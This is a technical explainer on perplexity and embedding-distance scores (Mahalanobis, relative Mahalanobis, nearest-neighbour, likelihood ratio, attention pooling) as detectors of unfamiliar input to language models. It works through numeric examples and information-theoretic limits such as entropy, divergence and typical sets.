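# Perplexity and embedding distance as signals of unfamiliar input to language models

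## What perplexity measures and what makes an input novel

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Researchers usually use it to compare models on the same unseen text, where lower perplexity means better prediction. They also use it to compare texts under a single model, treating a high value as a sign that a text is unlike the model's training data. Embedding distance serves this second purpose too, by measuring how far the model's internal representation of a text is from its representations of other texts. Both are novelty scores, numbers meant to rise as an input becomes less like a chosen set of reference texts.

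Suppose a model trained on data up to June receives a wire report in December saying that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed. The spelling is correct and the sentences read like those in thousands of other wire reports, but the event has no precedent. The numbers the model computes while processing the report may or may not show that the input is unusual, depending on what they measure and what "unusual" means.

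### Tokens, surprisal and the training cutoff

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer ones are split into several. The lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705* give the example of "beeaaaach", which is missing from a typical vocabulary and so is split into shorter pieces. If necessary, the pieces can be single letters, so the input never contains a token outside the model's vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, make this point about Jurafsky's own surname. An unseen name still gets some probability, however small, and there is no separate signal for unknown words.

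At each position, the model uses the tokens so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. This reduces the token's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With natural logarithms, surprisal is measured in nats. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.7 nats, one with probability 0.01 has 4.6, and one with probability 0.00001 has 11.5. Despite its name, surprisal is only arithmetic on a probability, and a high value does not imply that the model has noticed anything.

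A language model passes each token through a stack of layers before predicting the next one. Each layer computes a vector for the token, a list of numbers called a hidden state. Averaging a layer's hidden states over all the tokens in a text gives a single vector for the whole text, its embedding. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, built embeddings this way from the final layer. They measured how far each new embedding was from the reference embeddings, for instance by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the reference embeddings vary in each direction.

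The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, illustrate its effect with a model trained before 2023 that is asked which team the footballer Lionel Messi plays for. The model may give Paris Saint-Germain a higher probability than Inter Miami. When Messi changed clubs, the correct answer changed, but the question's wording stayed the same, and so did its surprisal under that model. The case fits what Yang and colleagues call concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, and no score computed from the question alone could register it. A score is more likely to register the change when the input is a news report, because the report itself states what has changed.

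### Perplexity on a short sentence

For a text of N tokens, perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

The sum runs over all the tokens, and p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to token i after processing the ones before it. *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that the formula divides by N because the probability of a text shrinks with every token added. Without this division, a long text would look stranger than a short one just because it is longer.

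We can compare the sentence "Mayor Martin closed the tower on Tuesday" with a version that replaces "Martin" with the rare surname "Oxenthwaite". The probabilities below are invented. For simplicity, we count each word as one token and assume that changing the name doesn't affect the other words' probabilities.

| Token | Probability (Martin) | Surprisal | Probability (Oxenthwaite) | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
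| Mayor | 0.02 | 3.9 | 0.02 | 3.9 |
| *surname* | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.00001 | 11.5 |
| closed | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| the | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| tower | 0.02 | 3.9 | 0.02 | 3.9 |
| on | 0.25 | 1.4 | 0.25 | 1.4 |
| Tuesday | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| **Total** | | 17.5 | | 26.0 |
| **Average** | | 2.5 | | 3.7 |
| **Perplexity** | | 12 | | 41 |

One rare name more than triples the sentence's perplexity, although the sentence describes the same mundane event. The effect shrinks quickly as texts get longer. In a 500-token report with the same average surprisal, the rare name still adds 8.5 nats, but averaged over all the tokens, this raises perplexity only from 12.2 to 12.4.

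Perplexity can also be read as a count of options. In *N-gram Language Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin imagine a language with three words, all colours. A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any sequence. Another model, which gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, has a perplexity of only 1.89 on "red red red red blue". Perplexity therefore depends on both the text and the model. The chapter also reports perplexities of 962, 170 and 109 on the same test text for three simple models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. Perplexity fell as the models took more of the preceding words into account. Perplexities are harder to compare when two models divide text into tokens differently.

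A perplexity of 41 is hard to interpret until the same model has scored some reference texts. Even then, a high value may arise because the text is inherently hard to predict, which theory separates from the mismatch between text and model.

Using perplexity to detect novelty assumes that text to which a model assigns low probability was rare in its training data. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this on OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. They found that the perplexity of a statement correlated highly with how often its short word sequences occur in that data. This is good evidence that perplexity measures how familiar the phrasing is, but weaker evidence that it measures familiarity with what a text reports, since a new event can be described entirely in common phrases.

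### Scoring the input and scoring the output

Studies compute perplexity on either the model's input or its output. Input scoring measures the perplexity of the text the model receives. Output scoring measures the perplexity of the text the model generates, such as a summary or translation, given the input. The literature calls both "perplexity", but results for one do not carry over to the other.

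Ren and colleagues measured the perplexity of a summarization model's outputs. They trained the model on BBC articles, then gave it articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Its summaries of these unfamiliar articles had lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles, whereas a novelty score should be higher for unfamiliar input. Ren and colleagues also describe a common failure in which the model summarized a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". A stock line like this is probably easy to predict, so a useless summary could still have low perplexity.

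Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, report results for both scoring outputs and scoring inputs. Among six output scores, perplexity had the worst average on a summarization task but came second on English-to-French translation. They explain the difference by the freedom each task allows. A source sentence leaves a translator little freedom, but an article has many valid summaries, so a summary's perplexity partly reflects that freedom. For Pythia-160M, a small model that only continues text, they scored the input directly, and perplexity came second of five methods, ahead of Mahalanobis distance. The models and test texts also differed, so the contrast does not isolate input scoring as the cause. Still, these results make a general claim such as "perplexity fails at detecting unfamiliar text" hard to defend unless it specifies which text was scored.

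Scoring the input is the more direct test for the report on the Eiffel Tower. An output score would depend on the model's task, and a faithful translation of the report might be easy to predict.

### Four things called novel

Suppose the reference texts are ordinary news reports, and one of them includes the sentence "The Eiffel Tower closed on Tuesday morning, its operator said." Changing this sentence can make it novel in four different ways.

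| What is novel | The invented report |
|---|---|
| Garbled or rare wording | "Teh Eifel Towre clsoed on Tusday mornign, its oprator said." |
| Unfamiliar genre or source | "towers shut AGAIN lol. told u we shouldve done the boat" |
| Unfamiliar topic | "Rivets from the Eiffel Tower show hairline cracks along slag layers in the iron, its operator said." |
| Unprecedented event in ordinary prose | "The Eiffel Tower collapsed on Tuesday morning, its operator said." |

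Perplexity detects garbled wording most easily, since misspellings break common words into unlikely sequences of tokens. When Haller and colleagues altered simple factual statements, the edits that damaged the surface of the text (typos, stray punctuation and inverted word order) all raised the perplexity that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct assigned to them. Translating the statements into French or Spanish did not measurably raise it. Neither did negating them, even though negation turns a true statement into a false one. However, the dataset held both true and false statements, so a rise in perplexity for one group could have cancelled a fall for the other in the average.

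Arora, Huang and He (2021) distinguish genre from topic more formally in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, dividing the features of a text into two sets. Semantic features, such as the words that mark a review as positive, help to assign a label. Background features, such as genre or formality, are independent of the label. Moving from film reviews to book reviews is mostly a background shift, because "book" replaces "movie" but "best" and "beautifully" still signal praise. A semantic shift occurs when the input belongs to a class absent from the reference texts, for instance when a flight-booking system gets a request for meal vouchers. Perplexity responds to both sets of features, so a change of genre can dominate the score even when the user cares only about topic.

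The collapse of the tower fits neither category well. The genre is unchanged, and a classifier that sorts news by subject could file the report under the same subject as the one about the closure. At the one word that differs, the model may well give "collapsed" a much lower probability than "closed", but it computes every later probability with "collapsed" in the context. Sentences about rubble and rescue crews then follow much as they would after the collapse of any other building. How much the novelty still affects the average has to be measured.

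These senses of novelty also call for different responses. Hofmann and colleagues note that some researchers distinguish anomalies, which one usually removes from the data, from novelties, which one should study. A garbled report is an anomaly and a report of a collapsed landmark is a novelty, but an operator cannot use a single novelty score to tell them apart.

### Near and far shifts

Researchers call a text out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different source or process than the reference texts, and in-distribution otherwise. Hofmann and colleagues define a text as OOD if its probability under the process that generated the reference texts falls below some small value. That process is reasonably clear when the reference texts are BBC articles, but much less clear when they are the training data of a large general-purpose model, which is often secret, covers nearly everything,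 and is introduced in several phases. A CNN article may be OOD relative to a BBC collection but still very familiar to the model that scores it.

OOD texts also differ in how far they are from the training data. Ren and colleagues treat articles from other news publishers as a near shift from BBC articles, and forum posts and chat dialogues as far shifts. They support this ordering with counts of the word sequences each collection shares with the BBC articles. Yang and colleagues illustrate the same scale with images. Vehicles are far from animals, an unseen dog breed is near to known breeds, and a third, fine-grained level covers subtle differences, such as those between similar-looking medical conditions.

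All of these distances measure differences between texts, not the historical importance of the events they describe. The report of the collapse shares all but one word with a routine notice, so it is about as small a shift in wording as possible.

### AUROC and FPR95

Tests of novelty scores often report two numbers. The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks et al., 2018) describes it as the probability that an anomalous example gets a higher score than a normal one. Suppose three ordinary reports have perplexities of 10, 14 and 20, and two OOD texts have perplexities of 18 and 31. The text at 31 scores higher than all three ordinary reports, and the text at 18 scores higher than those at 10 and 14 but not the one at 20. The OOD text therefore has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs,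 so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a lower value means the score tends to rank unfamiliar inputs as more familiar than familiar ones. Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.424 for output perplexity on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles.

How well perplexity detects novel inputs also depends on how they are novel. Arora and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, further on each set of reference texts and scored the inputs by perplexity. On twelve pairs of datasets that differed mainly in background, AUROC ranged from 0.680 to 0.989. It was 0.602 when the reference texts came from the five most frequent HuffPost news categories and the OOD texts came from the other 36. This low score is partly due to the texts themselves, since a classifier trained on word counts from both groups reached only 0.720.

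AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but someone running a detector has to pick one. The usual choice, which Hofmann and colleagues follow, is the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution texts as normal. FPR95 is the share of OOD texts that pass as normal at that threshold. With only three ordinary reports, accepting all of them comes closest to 95%, which puts the threshold at 20. The OOD text at 18 then passes as normal, so FPR95 is 50%.

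A score can have a respectable AUROC but a poor FPR95. When Hofmann and colleagues gave Pythia-160M articles about long Covid, input perplexity had an AUROC of 0.895, yet 68.6% of the articles passed as normal. The model's training data dates from 2020, so this test is fairly close to one using news from after a cutoff. However, the articles combine a new subject with specialist medical vocabulary, and perplexity cannot separate the effects of the two.

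Studies define FPR95 in two ways, depending on which class they treat as positive. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) treats in-distribution texts as positive, so a false positive is an OOD text accepted as normal. Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD texts as positive, set the threshold to catch 95% of them, and measure the share of normal texts that trigger an alarm. This is the false-alarm rate that readers often take FPR95 to be. Arora and colleagues report it as FAR95, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a reinforcement learning benchmark, still uses this definition. According to *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), studies cite one another while switching between the two definitions without explanation.

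On the five texts above, catching both OOD texts requires a threshold below 18. The ordinary report, which scores 20, is then a false alarm, so the rate is 33%, compared with 50% under the other definition. Every FPR95 value below is the share of OOD texts that the detector misses.

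## How hidden states become a distance score

Perplexity needs only a model and a text, but an embedding distance also needs reference texts.

### From reference texts to a threshold

Ren and colleagues set out the procedure for models that generate text. For their summarization model, it works as follows:

1. Run 10,000 BBC articles through the model and compute each one's embedding, the average of its final-layer hidden states.
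2. Compute the mean of the 10,000 embeddings, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much they vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together.
3. Compute a new article's embedding z in the same way, and then its Mahalanobis distance: MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).
4. Flag the article as OOD if the distance exceeds a threshold.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, shrinks differences in directions where the reference embeddings vary a lot and magnifies them where the embeddings vary little. The formula gives a squared distance, but leaving out the square root does not change how texts rank.

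Hofmann and colleagues set the usual 95% threshold using separate validation texts. The mean and covariance fit the texts they came from a little too closely, so a threshold based on those same texts would be too low and flag too many normal inputs.

The covariance matrix also takes a lot of text to estimate. Ren and colleagues' translation model has embeddings of 512 numbers, so the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. They estimated it from 100,000 sentence pairs. The number of reference texts must exceed the number of dimensions, or the matrix has no inverse and the distance can't be computed.

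Computing a mean and a covariance amounts to fitting a Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. Under that Gaussian, the negative logarithm of an embedding's probability density is half its Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. A large distance therefore means that the embedding would be improbable if the reference embeddings followed that Gaussian.

The reason for expecting a bell curve comes from image recognition. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) recorded the vector that trained image classifiers compute just before their final layer. They fitted a separate mean for each class but one covariance matrix for all classes, and scored a new image by its distance to the nearest class mean. If every class forms a Gaussian cluster with the same covariance, the probability of each class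 given the vector has exactly the form that a standard classifier's final layer computes.

A classifier can have this form even if its vectors don't form Gaussian clusters, and Lee and colleagues concluded only that the vectors "might" be Gaussian. As a check, they assigned each image to the class with the nearest mean, which was as accurate as the original classifier. News articles don't come with such classes, so Ren and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to all of them. The argument from classifiers doesn't cover this step, so whether one Gaussian describes a collection of articles well has to be tested.

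### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the reference embeddings have only two dimensions, which are uncorrelated, with mean (0, 0) and variances of 4 in the first dimension and 0.25 in the second. The Mahalanobis distance of a point (x, y) is then x²/4 + y²/0.25.

In this example, the reference embeddings are centred at (0, 0), and their two coordinates are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Text A has its embedding at (3, 0) and text B at (0, 1.5). B is closer to the centre in ordinary distance, at 1.5 against 3, but it is 3 standard deviations away and A is only 1.5. The squared Mahalanobis distance is therefore 9/4 = 2.25 for A and 2.25/0.25 = 9 for B. If the reference embeddings are Gaussian, 95% of them score below 5.99, so a detector with that threshold flags B and passes A.

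Real embeddings have hundreds of correlated dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same after a rotation to the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the directions in which the embeddings vary independently. The distance is the sum, over these directions, of the squared offset divided by the variance. Each direction adds 1 on average for a reference text, so with 512 dimensions a typical reference text scores about 512. Like a perplexity, the score is hard to interpret on its own.

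### Subtracting a background

A sum over hundreds of directions can obscure the few that distinguish unfamiliar input. Ren, Fort and colleagues studied this in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), using two collections of small photographs that contain different classes of object. The unfamiliar photographs stood out along the 120 directions with the greatest variance. Along the remaining directions they scored much like familiar ones, but those directions still made up a large part of the total.

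Their remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, fits a second Gaussian to a broader background collection and subtracts the distance to it:

RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

Suppose the background embeddings in the example are also centred on (0, 0), with variances of 9 and 1.

| | Text A at (3, 0) | Text B at (0, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance | 3 | 1.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance to reference texts | 9/4 = 2.25 | 2.25/0.25 = 9 |
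| Mahalanobis distance to background | 9/9 = 1 | 2.25/1 = 2.25 |
| **Relative Mahalanobis distance** | **1.25** | **6.75** |

B still scores higher, so in two dimensions the subtraction changes little. It helps more when we add a third dimension in which the reference and background embeddings both have a variance of 1. If A has a value of 3 in this dimension and B has 0, A's Mahalanobis distance rises by 9 to 11.25, above B's. A's distance to the background also rises by 9, so its relative distance stays at 1.25. The subtraction cancels directions in which the reference texts vary just as text in general does, and keeps those in which they are distinctive. In the photograph experiment, it reduced the contribution of the uninformative directions almost to zero. Plain Mahalanobis distance performed nearly as well once the models had been trained further on the labelled reference data, perhaps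 because that training had already suppressed such directions.

For image classifiers, the background was the whole training set with the class labels ignored. A single collection of articles has no classes to compare with the whole, so Ren and colleagues used 10,000 documents from C4, a large collection of English web pages, as the background. For translation they used pairs of sentences from the web, and got very similar results with sentences from C4.

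They read a positive relative distance as a sign that a text is OOD and a negative one as a sign that it is not. However, zero is not an exact dividing line, because the formula leaves out a constant that depends on how widely each Gaussian spreads. With that constant included, text A is about 1.6 times as probable under the reference Gaussian as under the background Gaussian, despite its positive score of 1.25. Omitting the constant doesn't change how texts rank, but a threshold set on validation texts is safer than zero.

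### Neighbours and directions

A single Gaussian can fit the reference embeddings badly when the reference texts fall into separate groups. If half the embeddings lie near −5 along some axis and half near 5, their mean is 0. A new text at 0 then gets the lowest possible Mahalanobis distance along that axis, although no reference text is near it.

A nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem by measuring the distance to individual reference embeddings. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) scaled every embedding to length 1 and took the Euclidean distance from the new embedding to its k-th nearest reference embedding. When k is above 1, a single stray reference text cannot give nearby inputs a low score on its own. Sun, Ming and colleagues used k = 50 for a photograph collection with 10 classes and k = 200 for one with 100 classes.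 Ren and colleagues used k = 1,000 when they tested the method on text.

The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the reference data. Sun and colleagues had reason to avoid such an assumption because the embeddings of their image classes failed a statistical test for being Gaussian. The score does assume that ordinary distance between embeddings is meaningful. It weights all directions equally, so it lacks the adjustment that separated texts A and B. It also requires storing every reference embedding, whereas Mahalanobis distance needs only a mean and a matrix.

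Cosine distance compares the directions of embeddings and ignores their lengths. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, applied it to LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. They represented each text by the hidden state of its last token instead of an average. The model computes that state with the whole text in context.

Cosine distance works only if embeddings point in different directions. When Liu and colleagues compared pairs of user requests, the average cosine similarity was about 0.999 in the older model RoBERTa, so nearly all its embeddings pointed the same way. In the smallest LLaMA model, it was between 0.47 and 0.55. Liu and colleagues attribute the success of cosine distance to LLaMA's embeddings being evenly spread, but the embeddings are only more evenly spread than RoBERTa's, since vectors with no preferred direction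 would have an average similarity close to 0. Cosine distance also separated familiar from unfamiliar texts with only one example per class, while Mahalanobis distance did no better than chance because one example gives no estimate of how much a class varies.

The length of an embedding also distorts Mahalanobis distance. In the two-dimensional example, halving text B's embedding to (0, 0.75) cuts its score from 9 to 2.25, low enough to pass as normal. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found this problem in image classifiers. Vectors drawn from a high-dimensional Gaussian should all have nearly the same length, but the lengths Müller and Hein measured varied far more. Images with short vectors got low scores whether or not they were familiar. This may explain why detectors sometimes miss an entirely black image, which activates the network only weakly and so produces a short vector.

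Müller and Hein correct for this by dividing each vector by its length, z/‖z‖, before fitting the Gaussian and scoring. The correction improved detection for 41 of 44 image models, and two of the three exceptions already had well-behaved lengths. It assumes that length carries little useful information about novelty. They did not test it on language models, whose embedding lengths may behave differently.

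### Classifiers and likelihood ratios

If a background collection is available, one can also train a classifier to distinguish its embeddings from those of the reference texts. Ren and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier, which computes a weighted sum of an embedding's dimensions, and used its "background" score as the novelty score. This method relies on unfamiliar inputs resembling the background texts, or at least falling on the same side of the classifier's boundary.

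Ren and colleagues showed that relative Mahalanobis distance reduces to such a classifier if the two Gaussians have the same covariance. The squared terms then cancel, leaving a weighted sum that can only produce a straight boundary. When the covariances differ, relative distance can produce a curved one. The two-dimensional example is an extreme case because both collections have their mean at (0, 0) and differ only in spread, so no straight line separates them and the classifier would learn nothing. When the means are far apart, a straight boundary may be enough, and it requires estimating fewer numbers.

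The same idea of subtracting a background works on probabilities. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compared a base model, trained on general text, with a version fine-tuned on the reference texts, meaning trained further on them. Their score is the likelihood ratio:

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

The logarithm of the ratio is the text's total surprisal under the fine-tuned model minus its total surprisal under the base model. Fine-tuning on legal documents lowers the surprisal of a new legal document, so its ratio is low. The same fine-tuning lowers a recipe's surprisal little or not at all, so the recipe's ratio is higher.

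The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that the best way to decide which of two known distributions produced a text is to compare its probabilities under both. Scoring a text only by its probability under the fine-tuned model is equivalent to assuming that every string is equally likely under the alternative. Hardly any strings are readable language, so this assumption poorly describes the unfamiliar texts a detector will receive. Zhang and colleagues assume instead that an unfamiliar text is still ordinary human language, which the base model approximates.

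The ratio cancels out the high surprisal of the mayor's surname from the previous section, "Oxenthwaite", if the base and fine-tuned models give it the same probability. It would also cancel out the surprisal of "collapsed" in the Eiffel Tower report if both models gave that word the same low probability. The ratio measures how much more predictable fine-tuning made a text, and fine-tuning on older news may raise the probability of a report of an unprecedented collapse as much as that of any other report.

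Short inputs are also hard to score because they contain few tokens to compare. For questions, Zhang and colleagues therefore also had the fine-tuned model write an answer, then scored the question and answer together. When asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the United States, a model fine-tuned on mathematics problems calculated the percentage of states that have them and gave 30 as its final answer. This needless arithmetic is much easier to recognise as out of place than the question itself.

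### What averaging hides

Most embedding scores start by averaging hidden states over tokens, which can erase what makes a text unusual. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with artificial two-token texts that have two-dimensional hidden states. In every reference text, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In every OOD text, the tokens lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). None of the OOD tokens is close to a reference token, yet both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance, neighbour search or classifier applied to the averages can tell them apart.

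In a 500-token report on the collapse of the Eiffel Tower, the hidden state for "collapsed" gets 1/500 of the weight in the average. The word can affect the average by more than that, because it also influences the hidden states of later tokens. Even so, averaging is least suitable for texts like this, with one surprising word and 499 ordinary ones.

The method that Hofmann and colleagues propose, AP-OOD, replaces the equal weights with learned ones, a technique called attention pooling. It learns a vector w with as many dimensions as a hidden state and computes its dot product with each token's hidden state, which is larger when the two point the same way. It multiplies these products by a constant β and converts them into weights that add up to 1, giving tokens with larger products more weight. The weighted average of the hidden states, multiplied by w, gives one number for the text. AP-OOD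 computes the same number for all the reference texts joined together, and the squared difference between the two numbers is the distance. In practice it learns many such vectors and adds up their distances:

d² = Σⱼ (wⱼ · z̄ⱼ − wⱼ · μⱼ)²

Here z̄ⱼ is the text's weighted average under vector wⱼ, and μⱼ is the weighted average for the reference texts.

We can follow this on the two-token texts with w = (1, 1) and β = 1:

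| | Reference text | OOD text |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) and (1, −1) |
| Dot products with w | 2 and −2 | 0 and 0 |
| Weights | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Weighted average | (0.96, 0.96) | (0, 0) |
| Weighted average · w | 1.93 | 0 |
| **Squared distance** | **0** | **3.7** |

The joined reference texts also give 1.93, so the reference text has a distance of 0 and the OOD text has a distance of 1.93², or about 3.7. If β were 0, all tokens would get equal weight. The formula would reduce to ordinary Mahalanobis distance if there were as many vectors as dimensions.

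AP-OOD can learn its vectors from reference texts alone, while the language model's weights stay fixed. Training makes the distances of the reference texts small. Setting w to zero would achieve this trivially, so the objective also rewards longer vectors. In Hofmann and colleagues' run on the two-token texts, w settled near one of the two places where reference tokens lie. For that run, they replaced the dot product with squared distance as the similarity measure, which they say works better in few dimensions. If background texts are available, a variant of the objective also increases their distances.

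In tests on summarization inputs, AP-OOD missed far fewer unfamiliar articles than averaging did. But it does not detect surprising words in general. The word "collapsed" would get more than 1/500 of the weight only if its hidden state aligned well with one of the learned vectors, and training on ordinary news gives no particular reason to expect that.

Another option is to score each token separately instead of pooling. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), a paper on detecting failures in robot-control models, computes a Mahalanobis distance at each token position and reports that this works better. It suggests this is because hidden states are distributed differently at different positions. The gain may not carry over to news, where the kind of word at a given position varies from article to article.

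### Which layer to measure

All these scores depend on which layer supplies the hidden states. Ren and colleagues used the final layer, but Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers of an image classifier often separated unfamiliar images better. They computed a distance at every layer and took a weighted sum, with weights set using validation examples. *LPDS* (2026), a study of how robustly language models solve variations of the same reasoning problem, computes the distance both at a chosen layer and on the token vectors that enter the first layer. Those vectors depend only on which tokens occur, so averaging them loses word order.

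A score can also measure how the distance changes between layers. *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes such a score for mathematical answers. These consist mostly of digits and a few symbols, so answers to very different problems have similar final embeddings. The score is the average size of the change in Mahalanobis distance between successive layers. For example, distances of 10, 12 and 11 at three successive layers give a score of 1.5, while distances of 10, 30 and 11 give 19.5, even though both end at 11.

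In a 32-layer Llama 2 model trained on simple arithmetic problems, embeddings changed little from layer to layer until about layer 20. The changes then grew, and soon shrank again for familiar problems but stayed large for unfamiliar ones. Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that trajectories are more likely to differ when their endpoints coincide. The proof treats the embeddings at different layers as independent, although each layer computes its output from the one before, so the measurements are better evidence. Both the proof and the measurements concern answers that the model generates. The case for using trajectories is weaker for news, because Wang and colleagues did not find the same crowding of final embeddings in ordinary text generation.

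## What theory says the scores can and cannot show

A novelty score should rise with unfamiliarity, but perplexity and embedding distance also depend on other properties of a text. A short derivation for perplexity separates the effect of unfamiliarity from the effects of these other properties.

### Entropy plus divergence

Suppose a source q, such as a news agency, produces texts and a model p scores them. The source produces a text x with probability q(x), which nobody knows in practice. We can split the text's surprisal under the model into two parts:

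−log p(x) = −log q(x) + log( q(x) / p(x) )

Averaging both sides over texts from q gives

average surprisal = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

H(q) is the entropy of the source, the average surprisal under a model whose probabilities matched the source's exactly. KL(q ‖ p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra surprisal caused by the difference between p and q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q match. Dividing the sum of the two terms by the number of tokens and taking the exponential gives the perplexity.

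Only the divergence reflects a mismatch between model and source. A source can be foreign to the model and still have low perplexity if its texts are repetitive. Automated stock-market bulletins might be an example:

| | Entropy | Divergence | Average surprisal | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference news reports | 3.0 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 22.2 |
| Foreign bulletins | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 18.2 |

The bulletins have five times the divergence but look more normal, because their entropy is 0.6 lower and their divergence is only 0.4 higher. We can't tell from perplexity alone how much of it comes from divergence, because the entropy of an unknown source is also unknown.

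Embedding distance can also make unfamiliar texts look more normal than the reference texts. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, splits a group's mean squared distance into two terms: the squared distance between the group's centre and the reference centre, and the group's spread around its own centre. With 512 dimensions, the reference texts have a mean squared distance of about 512, all from spread. If an unfamiliar group's centre lies at a squared distance of 100 but the group has only half the spread, its mean is 100 + 256 = 356, which is lower than the reference mean. Saghir found such reversals in real text.

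### Higher likelihood for unfamiliar images

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) explains that training a model to maximise the likelihood of its data also minimises the model's divergence from the source of that data. Even so, a model can give a high likelihood to an input that is very different from its training data, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained Glow, a network that computes an exact probability density for an image, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and found that it gave high likelihoods to photographs of house numbers.

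New CIFAR-10 images had an average surprisal of 3.464 bits per pixel value, compared with 2.389 for the house-number images. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the average difference is about 3,300 bits per image. Images of a single colour scored even lower, at 0.589. The reversal also occurred in PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, much as a language model predicts a text token by token. Averaging five separately trained Glow models did not remove the reversal.

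Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the spread of pixel values. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less, so they lie inside the range the model has learned. Fading images towards grey raised their likelihood, as expected under this explanation. The reversal occurred in only one direction, as a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers. This fits the derivation above, because switching to the more varied collection probably raises both entropy and divergence.

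Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, found that simple images always had the highest likelihoods and complex ones tended to have the lowest. They corrected for this by estimating each image's complexity with a general image compressor, and the corrected score matched or beat the best detectors of the time. In terms of the derivation, the compressor roughly estimates the entropy, and subtracting it leaves something closer to the divergence.

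*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar failure outside images, in a model of DNA sequences, which, like text, consist of discrete symbols.

### Typical sets

If unfamiliar inputs can have unusually low surprisal, a detector could flag deviations in both directions. The relevant concept from information theory is the typical set, which contains the sequences whose average surprisal is within a small margin of the source's entropy. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, give the example of a source that emits independent ones and zeros, with ones 75% of the time. Its entropy is 0.56 nats per digit. For sequences of 100 digits, the numbers are:

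| Sequence | Probability of one such sequence | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ones | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.29 |
| 75 ones and 25 zeros | 4 × 10⁻²⁵ | 0.56 |
| 50 ones and 50 zeros | 4 × 10⁻³⁷ | 0.84 |

The sequence of 100 ones is the most probable single sequence, but the source will almost never emit it. About 98% of the time it emits a sequence with between 65 and 85 ones, because there are so many such sequences. The first and last rows are therefore both atypical, one with too little surprisal and the other with too much. Similarly, a page that repeats one sentence fifty times has very low perplexity but is as unlike ordinary news as a garbled page.

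In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) built a test that flags inputs whose average surprisal is far above or below the reference average. It detected several image collections that plain likelihood had missed. Its success depends on how much the reference texts vary. If the reference average is 3.1 nats and ordinary reports routinely differ by 0.3, bulletins averaging 2.9 would not stand out. The test would also miss a foreign source with an entropy of 2.6 and a divergence of 0.5, because these add up to exactly the reference average.

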